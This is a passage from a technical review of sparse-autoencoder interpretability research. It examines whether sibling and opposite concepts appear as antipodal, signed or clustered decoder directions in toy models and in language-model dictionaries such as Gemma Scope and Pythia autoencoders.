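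Bal's evidence does not establish the conclusion that the autoencoder learned one latent for each shared axis and that better training cannot fix this. Bal matched each feature only to the latent with the highest absolute cosine, and there were 128 latents for 22 features. Another latent could point along feature 8 with a cosine of 0.999 and fire on it reliably, and the matching would still choose the latent pointing the opposite way, whose absolute cosine is 0.9997. A ReLU autoencoder with only one latent per axis would also have to reconstruct feature 8 from latents that point in other directions.

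Some of the numbers also varied widely between runs. In Bal's first set of runs, autoencoders with 13 active latents recovered 11% of the well-represented features on average, while a later run with stricter control over random variation recovered 18 of 22. Three of those 18 never activated their matched latent, and all three belonged to antipodal pairs. The main comparison used one training run per autoencoder, so it shows that the matching error can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

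### Signed latents for opposite pairs

An autoencoder whose latents can be negative needs only one latent for an antipodal pair. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) designed one for language models in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and first tested it on known directions. Each latent outputs zero when its pre-activation is near zero and can otherwise be positive or negative, so it can add or subtract its decoder direction.

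The simplest test used antipodal pairs of features in a plane, and the two members of a pair were never active together. With one active pair per input, an ordinary non-negative autoencoder with two latents per pair learned approximately one direction for each feature. The signed autoencoder, with half as many latents, learned one direction per pair and distinguished the members by sign. So a non-negative dictionary can reproduce an antipodal arrangement when it has enough latents and the data are simple.

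The result did not hold when more pairs were active. Wieciech and colleagues used 16 pairs and counted a pair as recovered if one latent lay close to the pair's axis and had the correct sign for both members. With two or more active pairs, the signed autoencoder recovered fewer than 5% of pairs. The best latent for each pair still had a correlation of about 0.55 with the pair's true signed value, so it retained some information about the sign.

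Much of this failure is probably due to the features lying in a plane. Sixteen evenly spaced axes in two dimensions are only about 11° from their neighbors, and many other combinations of features could produce the same sum as two active ones. Wieciech and colleagues got far better results with 128 axes in 512 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. Each axis was active on 5% of inputs, so six or seven were typically active at once. An active axis was positive 70% of the time and negative otherwise.

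| Autoencoder | Latents | Squared error | Positive slope | Negative slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | 128 | 0.0130 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Non-negative | 256 | 0.0100 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Signed | 128 | 0.0100 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

Each slope is the factor that best converts the autoencoder's estimates into the true values on one side of an axis, so 1 is ideal. The signed autoencoder matched a non-negative one with twice as many latents, even though several pairs were active at a time. With only 128 latents, the non-negative autoencoder largely lost the negative side, which was rarer. A narrow dictionary could therefore contain a latent for only the more common of two opposite siblings, so the pair would produce no negative cosine.

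Sharing a signed latent works well only for siblings that are nearly opposite. Wieciech and colleagues show that if two mutually exclusive, equally common features have a cosine *c* of zero or less, the best shared direction misses a fraction (1 + *c*)/2 of their squared length. This fraction is zero for an antipodal pair, a quarter for two corners of a triangle, 45% for two months in a perfect simplex of twelve, and half for perpendicular features. A signed autoencoder may still pair perpendicular features if it has too few latents, so a shared latent does not prove that two concepts are opposites.

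### Exclusive siblings in a large synthetic hierarchy

These tests use small sets of features, and most leave out the parent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a much larger dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child can be active only when its parent is. Siblings are mutually exclusive, so if several would be active at once, the generator keeps one at random and switches off the others. The generator also adds weak random correlations between features. On average, 34 features are active at a time.

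The feature directions start out random, and a short optimisation then reduces their overlap. Neither step uses the tree, so siblings are no closer together or further apart than unrelated features. Any consistent positive or negative cosine between sibling latents would therefore have to come from the autoencoder.

The generator also makes a child's strength proportional to its parent's, apart from random variation that is typically around a tenth of its average. This makes absorption easier, because the child is weak whenever its parent is.

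Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because autoencoders used on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. They scored each latent on how well its activity identified its best-matching feature, using the F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Of the five types of autoencoder they tested, Matryoshka autoencoders did best, at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained most of the information needed to identify those features.

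Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one at a time, explained the most variance but scored poorly on feature recovery, so the best reconstruction again came with worse features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the random correlations, most autoencoders explained more variance but their F1 scores fell slightly, which is consistent with the mixing seen in the smaller experiments. The autoencoders ranked much the same when the hierarchy was deeper, with two children per parent and up to six levels.

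None of these scores measures siblings separately. The score that compares decoder directions with the true ones pairs each latent with a different feature, so no latent counts twice, but it ignores the sign of the cosine. A latent that points the wrong way would have a low F1 score, because it would not fire on its feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report cosines between the decoder directions of siblings, and they do not compare features that have exclusive siblings with features that have none.

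The dataset would be a sensitive test of both because it contains 2,688 groups of four siblings, or 16,128 sibling pairs. For random directions, the average cosine over even a tenth of those pairs would vary by only about 0.001, so a shift of 0.01 in the average cosine between sibling latents would be easy to detect. Comparing the shift across widths and L0 values would show how much it depends on the autoencoder's settings.

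## Opposite decoder directions in language-model autoencoders

In autoencoders trained on language models, the clearest cases of opposite decoder directions involve latents that are active very often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent *dense* if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They mainly studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. These autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, so activations are never negative.

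### How dense latents pair up

For each latent *i*, Sun and colleagues look for the partner *j* that gives the highest product of two cosines, one between encoder directions and one between decoder directions:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

This antipodality score is close to 1 when both cosines are close to −1. Two nearly identical latents would also get a high score, but Sun and colleagues found that scores approached 1 only for opposite latents. A score above 0.9 therefore means that both cosines are below −0.9. Chance doesn't produce such values, since among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one most nearly opposite to a given direction would typically have a cosine of about −0.08 with it.

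Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in TopK autoencoders, in GPT-2 small and at another layer of Gemma. Scores correlated strongly with how often a latent was active, so it is mainly dense latents that have near-opposite partners. Latents for individual months or breeds are sparse, which is evidence against the idea that siblings usually form antipodal pairs.

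It is weaker evidence against milder repulsion. If two latents have a cosine of −0.3 in both the encoder and the decoder, the product of the two cosines is only 0.09. The network could also still store features antipodally when a latent has no opposite partner, since Bal found latents that lay along the shared axis of two opposite features but fired for only one of them.

An earlier paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had noticed opposite latents among the ten densest in GPT-2 small. The less dense member of each pair seemed uninterpretable, and the paper conjectured that training had failed: one latent was cancelling spurious activations of the other. Cancellation requires both latents to be active on the same token, which opposite encoder directions make unlikely. If the encoder directions are *e* and −*e*, and the thresholds including biases are $t_1$ and $t_2$, the latents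 are active when

$$e\cdot x>t_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e\cdot x<-t_2$$

Both conditions can hold only if $t_1+t_2$ is negative. Otherwise, the two latents cannot be active together whatever they represent, so the fact that they never are is not evidence that they represent mutually exclusive concepts.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense latents are a product of training the autoencoder. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents, whereas dense latents still appeared when they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents. The activations therefore vary along these directions on a large share of tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether each direction represents two features or one variable with two ends.

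### What the pairs encode

Dense latents are a small part of a dictionary. At Gemma's last layer, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents linked to the first letter of the next token. They reported that these were a fifth of all dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents out of 16,384 latents in total.

Many dense latents track a quantity that has a value on every token. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. One pair at the last layer correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Another kind of pair reconstructs most of the first principal component of the activations. The low and high ends of such a quantity can be opposites, such as early and late in a sentence, but they are not separate concepts the way two months are.

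Other pairs are closer to mutually exclusive categories. At layer 2, one latent was active on words with substantial meaning, while its partner was active on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in". In the middle layers, the distinction a pair made could change from text to text. One pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

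To test these changing pairs, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. A second language model judged which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled more. For the 11 pairs where steering worked best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions may track the current topic. If so, the two latents represent alternatives within a passage but have no fixed meanings that could make them siblings.

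The 21 letter latents look more like siblings, since the next token has only one first letter, but they are not mutually exclusive. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so on average more than two are active at a time. Their antipodality scores also varied widely. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of all dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

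### Why one variable can need two latents

Dorrell explains the pairs with a model in which each input is a single number *x*. The best dictionary has one latent if *x* is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, and generally has two latents pointing in opposite directions if *x* is above its minimum on more than half.

The reason is that the decoder's bias *b* can supply a constant value, and the latents have to supply only the difference. In one dimension, a decoder direction of length 1 can be only +1 or −1. When the penalty is small and reconstruction is nearly exact, the lowest possible average activation is

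$$\mathbb{E}\,|x-b|$$

The median minimises this average. If the median lies at one end of the range, all the other values are on the same side of it and one latent is enough. If it lies inside the range, the dictionary needs a latent for each side. Some examples are:

| Values of *x* | Best bias | Latents | How often each is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on 70% of inputs, positive on the rest | 0 | One | 30% |
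| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | Two, opposite | 50% |
| 1 on 70% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 1 | One | 30% |
| +1 on 1% of inputs, −1 on another 1%, 0 on the rest | 0 | Two, opposite | 1% |

In the second row, a single latent with a bias of 0 would have an average activation of 0.5, while the pair averages 0.25. Adding more latents would not lower the pair's average, even if some values formed a distant cluster, because each input would still need the same total activation.

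The second row resembles the dense pairs and fits the observation that dense latents are rarely active on more than half of tokens. In the third row, exactly one of two concepts is always present. The bias represents the more common concept and a latent represents the other, so the dictionary has no opposite pair.

The last row describes two rare siblings that the network stores in opposite directions. The dictionary should then contain two opposite *sparse* latents, but the correlation between antipodality and density suggests that such pairs are uncommon.

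Dorrell also reports, crediting Sun and colleagues, that the dense pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative activations. The explanation predicts this, because one latent can then cover both sides of the median. The derivation assumes an L1 penalty, whereas TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders limit the number of active latents. A bias in the middle of the range probably helps these autoencoders too, because both latents can stay off when the value is close to the bias, with only a small error.

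### Latents with two signs

If one axis takes two latents because activations can't be negative, allowing negative activations might let a single latent represent two opposed concepts. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) propose an autoencoder designed to do this. It keeps the *k* activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. For example, if the activations before selection are 0.9, −1.4, 0.3 and −0.2 and *k* is 2, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.3, while AbsTopK keeps −1.4 and 0.9.

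Zhu and colleagues illustrate the idea with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use "man" or "woman". One of their latents is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". This single example shows that a signed latent can represent two sibling concepts, but not how many latents do.

Their benchmark results are also indirect. In one test, a classifier learns from male professors and female nurses, and removing selected latents should make it rely on profession instead of gender. AbsTopK did better than TopK in all eight combinations of model and layer, scoring 0.27 against 0.20 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, for example. Other results were mixed. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, small sets of TopK latents classified text slightly better than AbsTopK ones, scoring 0.84 against 0.81.

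Zhu and colleagues report lower reconstruction error for AbsTopK in most settings. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reduced the error by 30% to 40% on synthetic data but increased it on activations from a language model and a vision model. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflicting results. Signed latents can also pair unrelated features, so a lower error would not show that a latent's positive and negative sides represent opposites.

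Wieciech and colleagues trained their signed autoencoder on activations from a middle layer of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The activations came from the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream, which is the vector passed from layer to layer. They mainly compared it with a Gated autoencoder, which calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and whose activations are never negative.

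With about 64 active latents per token, the signed autoencoder with 16,384 latents explained nearly the same share of the variance as the Gated one with 32,768. The differences ranged from −0.008 to +0.022. This is weak evidence that dictionaries are full of opposite pairs that one signed latent can replace, because many latents in the Gated autoencoder never became active. For the feed-forward output of Pythia-1B, 74% were inactive, leaving about 8,600 in use, fewer than the roughly 16,350 in use in the signed autoencoder.

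Between 8% and 77% of signed latents used both signs enough for each side to be measured, depending on the model and the place in the layer. Wieciech and colleagues had to look at the text that activated the latents to find out whether the two signs had opposite meanings.

### A blinded test for opposite meanings

Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 signed latents that used both signs, 25 from each of the six combinations of model and place. For each side of a latent, they collected eight of the passages with the strongest activation and four random passages where that side was active. They highlighted the active token but removed the strength and sign of the activation. Two language models independently described each side and then classified the relation between the sides as coherent opposition, the same domain without opposition, unrelated content, or indeterminate.

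The judges also saw three comparison groups of 30 items each: signed latents from AbsTopK autoencoders, near-antipodal pairs from Gated autoencoders, and random pairings of sides from different latents.

| Items judged | Coherent opposition | Unrelated content |
|---|---|---|
| 150 signed latents | 1.5% | 64% |
| 30 AbsTopK latents | Rare | 59% |
| 30 near-antipodal Gated pairs | Rare | 63% |
| 30 random pairings | 0% | 65% |

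The 1.5% is two of the 135 latents on which the judges reached a consensus (95% confidence interval: 0 to 4.7%). One of the exceptions contrasted plural nouns for concrete, countable things with abstract plural nouns. Near-antipodal pairs were about as likely as random pairs to have unrelated content.

The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.50, halfway between chance and full agreement. They correctly classified all four clear examples of opposites that Wieciech and colleagues had included as a check, but when both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, they recognised a relation in only 75% of cases. Both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the signed latents, or about 54. Even with only those 54 as the denominator, the two opposites give a rate of about 4%.

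The result for antipodal pairs is less precise because there were only 30 of them. If one such pair in 20 had opposite meanings, a sample of this size would contain none about a fifth of the time. The audit is therefore large enough to rule out the possibility that most near-antipodal pairs are recognisable opposites, but too small to reliably estimate what fraction are.

The category "same domain without opposition" is more relevant to siblings than opposition is, because two dog breeds or two months are rarely opposites and a careful judge would place them in that category. The reported figures leave about 35% of signed latents for this category and the indeterminate cases combined. Random pairings also leave 35%, and antipodal pairs leave at most 37%. The audit therefore gives no sign that siblings are unusually common among opposite directions, although a drop in indeterminate cases could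 hide an excess of siblings.

### Moving along a signed latent

A latent can have a consistent effect on the model's output even if nobody can name its two sides. Wieciech and colleagues tested this by changing one latent's activation from its current value *a* to a chosen value *a*\*, leaving the rest of the activation vector as it was:

$$x' = x+(a^*-a)\,d$$

They tried seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their score is the negative of the correlation between the changes at the two extremes. It is 1 if the two edits have exactly opposite effects and negative if they tend to raise and lower the same tokens.

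| Direction edited | Range of average scores |
|---|---|
| Signed latents | 0.52 to 0.97 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Near-antipodal Gated pairs | −0.71 to −0.38 |
| Random directions, edits of equal size | −0.49 to −0.35 |

If the network responded in proportion to the edit, adding and subtracting the same vector would always have opposite effects. It did not respond this way at these sizes, since adding and subtracting random directions disrupted the predictions in similar ways. The high scores for signed latents therefore show that the network responds to their directions in an orderly way.

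Wieciech and colleagues conclude that a signed latent acts as one axis, unlike an antipodal Gated pair. This difference is surprising if the pairs were very close to antipodal, because adding one latent's decoder direction would then be almost the same as subtracting the other's. The low scores suggest that many pairs were some distance from exactly opposite, or that the network responds to their directions much as it does to random ones.

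The conclusion may not hold for the dense pairs, whose cosines are mostly below −0.9. Sun and colleagues found that steering along some of those pairs did move the text towards different topics.

### Anticorrelation and untested siblings

Wieciech and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder learns to pair whichever features are most anticorrelated in the data, and that these pairs only occasionally form a recognisable opposition. This is plausible, but the audit compared meanings and did not test it. The high share of unrelated content would be consistent with this hypothesis, because rare siblings are barely more anticorrelated than rare unrelated features. It would be equally consistent with the autoencoder simply placing unrelated features on the same line to save latents.

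Testing whether the two features paired in a signed latent occur together less often than they do with other possible partners would require a separate measure of each feature, such as labelled text. The latent's own activations can't be used for this test, because an activation can't be positive and negative at once.

The network itself might also store unrelated features in opposite directions, as toy networks do with independent features when dimensions are scarce. So an antipodal pair with unrelated content is not necessarily an autoencoder error.

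All these studies started from opposite directions, or from the two sides of one latent, and then examined their meaning. None started from known siblings and measured the angles between them. Latents for the twelve months, arranged in a simplex, would be nearly perpendicular to one another, so no pair of them would appear in a sample of near-antipodal latents. Siblings may therefore have mildly negative cosines with one another even if opposite directions are poor evidence of opposite meanings.

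## Clusters of related latents and tests on concept families

Near-opposite decoder directions are a poor guide to opposite meanings. Sibling latents might be found among close neighbours, because nearby directions are a better guide to related meanings. How much studies of these neighbours reveal about siblings depends on how each study formed its groups and whether the members of a group exclude one another.

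### Latents that split

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, trained on the same one-layer transformer. The smallest had one latent for base64 text, the next had three and the largest had many more. They call this *feature splitting*. In a single UMAP plot of the decoder directions from all three dictionaries, the latents for base64, Arabic script and many other contexts formed tight clusters. They conclude that similar latents have small angles between their decoder directions, although a UMAP plot doesn't show how small.

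The members of a cluster are not always siblings. Of the three base64 latents, one is active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits, so these two are nearly mutually exclusive. The third responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Such strings also consist of letters and digits, so its meaning overlaps with those of the other two. Other latents split by context. A small dictionary has one latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while a larger one has separate latents for "the" in machine learning and in abstract algebra. These contexts can overlap, since a paper could easily be about both.

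Bricken and colleagues traced which latents had split from which by comparing activations instead of directions. They linked two latents if their activations had a cosine above about 0.4 on the tokens where one of them was active. The links did not form a tree, because some latents merged as others split. A latent in a large dictionary can therefore have several parents, with different siblings under each.

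Bricken and colleagues conjecture that networks store related features in "very tight superposition" because the features have similar effects on the output. For example, several features might be active on full stops in different contexts, but all of them should predict a token that begins with a space and a capital letter. The features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues had no such shared effects, because those networks only had to recover their features and did not use them to predict anything. The conjecture would explain why siblings could be close even if they never occur together. Month names are often followed by a day or a year, so the features for January and February would share much of their effect on the next token.

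Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a pair of latents that fits this account. In a TopK autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of Wikipedia text, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but both were active on only seven. The cosine similarity was 0.74 between their decoder directions and 0.21 between their encoder directions. Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the network's activations on 18 short prompts where neither latent was active, such as "His ultimate". Both additions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. The two sets of changes were almost proportional across prompts.

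The experiment tested a single pair, and Zhang and Wang chose the word "aim" after an exploratory search. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.74 should also have similar effects when added to the same activations. The experiment shows that the shared part of the two directions matters for prediction, but not that shared effects caused the network to store them close together.

### Families formed from joint activity

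Grouping latents by direction can't provide an independent test of whether related latents have similar directions. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) grouped latents by their activity instead. They trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of abstracts from 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers, with each abstract summarised in one vector.

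For each pair of latents, they divided the number of abstracts on which both were active by the number on which one of them was active, and ignored values below 0.1. They then kept only the strongest links that form a tree, and pointed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. A family consists of a parent latent and the rarer latents below it, and typically had five to seven members.

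O'Neill and colleagues argue that the children in a family are active with their parent but rarely with one another. They measured this by dividing the co-occurrence between parents and children by the co-occurrence among children. The median ratios were:

| Abstracts | 3,072 latents | 6,144 latents | 9,216 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 11.0 | 11.8 | 6.9 |
| Computer science | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

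The children were fairly separate in astrophysics but much less so in computer science, where the largest dictionary had a ratio close to 1. The method also favours high ratios. A tree has no loops, so two latents that often occur together tend to become parent and child instead of siblings. Because each vector covers a whole abstract, even true siblings can be active together when an abstract mentions both. O'Neill and colleagues used decoder cosines for another purpose, matching latents between dictionaries of different sizes.

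In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) formed families in a similar way from images. They made one latent the parent of another if it was active on at least 90% of the inputs that activated the other, weighted by activation strength. In a TopK autoencoder trained on embeddings from the vision model CLIP, about a third of the 6,144 latents belonged to the resulting hierarchy, which contained about 225 families with an average of 13 children each. All but one of the types of autoencoder they tested produced hierarchies with few latents below the second level.

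The one exception was a type of Matryoshka autoencoder, whose families were mostly sensible but not always taxonomic. One family contained various birds and also angels. Another grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions.

Grandien and colleagues computed their "sibling similarity" score from image embeddings rather than decoder directions. They averaged the embeddings of the 20 images that most strongly activated each child latent, then compared the averages. Because these averages also reflect whatever else is in the images, two latents with perpendicular decoder directions could score highly if both respond to objects photographed against the sky. The baseline similarity, for arbitrary pairs of latents in the TopK autoencoder, was 0.61 with CLIP but 0.03 with DINOv2.

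The study made no assumption about whether siblings exclude one another, and an image can show two kinds of bird. It found a gradual form of absorption, in which a parent latent stays active but weakens as its children strengthen. If the children's decoder directions also took on part of the parent's direction, the cosines between siblings would rise, as in the earlier calculation for partial absorption.

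### Latents that are active in the same passages

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents that co-occur also have similar decoder directions. They used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They split the text into 256-token blocks and counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block.

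Their main measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If each latent is active in a fraction *p* of blocks, and a block with one of them also contains the other with probability *q*, it is

$$\phi=\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

This is positive whenever the latents share blocks more often than chance predicts, even if they never share a token. In the earlier example of January and February, it is the +0.19 correlation across passages. So if latents with high phi coefficients tend to be neighbours, siblings that appear in the same passages would too. Prieto and colleagues found that words from the same passages cluster this way in their toy networks.

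Li and colleagues divided the latents into a few large groups, which they call "lobes", using only the phi coefficients. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. They then compared the lobes with the decoder directions in two ways:

| Test | Random comparison | Difference from the random result |
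|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the lobes and clusters formed from decoder cosines | Shuffled cluster labels | 954 standard deviations |
| Accuracy of a classifier that predicts a latent's lobe from its decoder direction | Random decoder directions | 74 standard deviations |

These numbers clearly show that the decoder directions contain information about co-occurrence, but not that the latents in a lobe are close together, because with thousands of latents even a faint pattern is many standard deviations from chance. For example, suppose every latent in one lobe has a component of 0.1 along a shared direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, an unrelated latent's component along that direction is typically about 0.02 in size. A classifier that knew the direction could classify about 99% of the latents correctly, although the average cosine within the lobe would be only 0.01.

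A lobe is also far broader than a family of siblings. The twelve months probably belong to the same lobe, but so do thousands of unrelated latents. A second analysis is more relevant because it compares individual pairs. Li and colleagues calculated the phi coefficient between each latent and its nearest neighbours by decoder cosine, and found that closer neighbours had higher coefficients. The effect was weaker at layer 0, where many latents respond to a single token, than at layer 12. One would expect this difference if the neighbours at layer 12 are close partly because the activations there contain information about the surrounding passage. However, Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms, and absorption or similar output effects could also contribute.

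### Components shared by several latents

If related latents are close because they share a part, that part should be recoverable from their decoder directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried this by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. Each latent of this *meta-autoencoder* represents a component that several of the original latents may share. In a dictionary for GPT-2 small, the latent for "Einstein" decomposed into components including ones for scientists, Germany and famous people.

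Leask and colleagues illustrate the idea with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine latents for combinations such as "blue square". If every input shows one object, the nine combinations are mutually exclusive. Suppose all six components are perpendicular and equally long. Two combinations that share a colour or a shape then have a cosine of 0.5, and two that share neither have a cosine of 0. Half of the 36 pairs share an attribute, so the average cosine is 0.25. Mutually exclusive latents can therefore have positive cosines because they share components.

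The paper also provides a way to bound the angle between latents that split from the same source. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 small by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. Adding a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine above about 0.7 with some latent in the smaller dictionary tended to worsen reconstruction, because it repeated information the smaller dictionary already had. They therefore treated the two latents as counterparts.

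If two latents in the larger dictionary each have a cosine of at least *c* with the same latent in the smaller one, the cosine between them is at least 2*c*² − 1. For *c* = 0.7, this minimum is −0.02, so siblings that meet the threshold can't point noticeably away from each other. If they have nothing else in common, their cosine is about *c*², or 0.49. The threshold for Gemma 2 2B was only 0.4, which would permit cosines as low as −0.68, although siblings with nothing else in common would still have a cosine of about 0.16.

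The result applies only to siblings that pass the threshold, and the comparison doesn't select for exclusion. A shared component could come from either the network or absorption. The meta-autoencoder also has its own sparsity objective, which could favour some decompositions over others.

### A test on WordNet families

Besides the theorem on when a parent latent replaces its children, *HiPACE* includes a test on named concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M on families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Each family has a parent, such as "fruit", and four to ten children that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary.

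For each concept, they estimated a direction from the network's activations and scored how well the decoder directions matched it. They then calculated the difference between the parent's score and the average score of its children:

$$\mathrm{gap}(F)=s_{\rm parent}(F)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{{\rm child},j}(F)$$

A large gap means that the dictionary represents what the family has in common better than it represents the individual members. The theorem predicts that the gap is largest where the sparsity threshold for replacing the children is low, so the two should be negatively correlated. For families of a given size, the threshold is lowest when the children differ least from one another.

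Zhang and colleagues used 50 families to choose the exact statistic for each layer and then tested it without changes on new families. All the correlations are rank correlations that control for family size:

| Layer | Families used to choose the statistic | New families | *p*-value on new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 0.002 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 0.002 |

The *p*-values come from 500 sets of randomised families, in which children from other families replaced the true ones. None of these sets produced a correlation as strong as the real families did, which gives *p* = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 sets. The correlation therefore depends on families having their true children, not just on their size. It was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

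Zhang and colleagues had originally planned a different test. Their preregistered measure was the share of a family's words for which the same latent was the most active. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the threshold but found +0.41. They traced the failure to family size, because in a family of *K* words any one latent is the most active for about 1/*K* of them by chance. They developed the gap statistic afterwards, and testing it on new families reduces the risk that it merely fits the first 50.

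Other explanations remain possible because Zhang and colleagues did not simultaneously match the real and randomised families on word frequency, length of decoder directions, depth in WordNet, and similarity of spelling or form. The gap and the estimated threshold also both depend on the network's activations, so part of the correlation may reflect how tightly a family clusters in the network. The link to the theorem is loose because the estimated threshold uses the size of the family instead of the number of children active at the same time. The theorem gives no threshold for mutually exclusive siblings.

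HiPACE does not measure the cosines between sibling latents, and the gap does not determine them. Suppose each score is the cosine with the best-matching latent, and a dictionary has one latent exactly along the parent's direction and one exactly along each child's. Every score is then 1 and the gap is 0, whether the children are 10° or 90° apart.

In a further experiment that bears indirectly on sibling geometry, Zhang and colleagues added parent and child directions to the activations at layer 6 and measured how much the parent word gained over its competitors. Both kinds of direction produced the same median shift, +0.052, while random directions had almost no effect. The equal shifts could mean that child directions contain much of the family's shared content, which would give siblings positive cosines, or that the same latent was the best match for both parent and child.

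### Close latents with similar explanations

The studies so far compare groups of latents, but Zhang and Wang tested the relation between direction and meaning on 95,206 individual pairs from 136 autoencoders. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it most strongly, and a second program converted the explanations into vectors. The similarity of two explanations had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the cosine between the decoder directions. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 autoencoders.

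Explanations such as "the month of January" and "the month of February" are very similar, so this result suggests that siblings tend to be closer than unrelated latents. But a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in ranks, so many siblings could still have cosines near or below zero. Explanations also don't distinguish siblings from duplicates, since two latents for January would get similar explanations.

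To separate these cases, Zhang and Wang examined where the latents in each pair are active. They compared pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 with pairs below 0.3, matched for how often their latents are active:

| Tokens on which the two latents are active | Cosine of at least 0.7 | Cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| One set largely inside the other | 16.1% | 1.2% |
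| Largely the same | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| Partly overlapping | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Most close pairs are thus active on at least some of the same tokens. Rare unrelated latents also almost never fire on the same token, so the 80% in the last column is not a sign of siblings. Latents that fire on separate tokens must also share a parent to count as siblings.

Zhang and Wang therefore asked a language model to judge the pairs with separate tokens, without telling it their cosines. It read up to eight passages for each latent and judged every pair twice. It classified 13.3% of the close pairs and 3.3% of the matched distant pairs as two subtypes of a common parent both times. For more than half the pairs in each group, there was too little evidence in at least one round to assess both latents. All the percentages for the matched groups are multiples of 3.3%, so each group may have contained as few as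 30 pairs. In that case, the model classified four close pairs and one distant pair as subtypes of a common parent in both rounds.

In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "they" and another on "he" and "she". The two latents shared no tokens in a fresh sample of text, but their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.76, far higher than random directions would have. Both are active on third-person pronouns, so they are sibling latents in the strict sense. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, two latents for different uses of the verb "be" shared few tokens and had a cosine of 0.79.

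Mutually exclusive siblings can therefore have strongly positive raw cosines in a trained dictionary. It is unclear how common this is, because Zhang and Wang selected these pairs for their high cosines, which would have excluded a family of siblings with cosines of −0.05.

### Starting from the siblings

None of these studies starts with a set of sibling concepts, confirms that their latents are not active on the same tokens, and reports the cosines between their decoder directions. HiPACE and the audit by Zhang and Wang come closest. HiPACE starts with named families but compares parents with children. The audit confirms that the latents in each pair are not active on the same tokens, but it selects the pairs by cosine.

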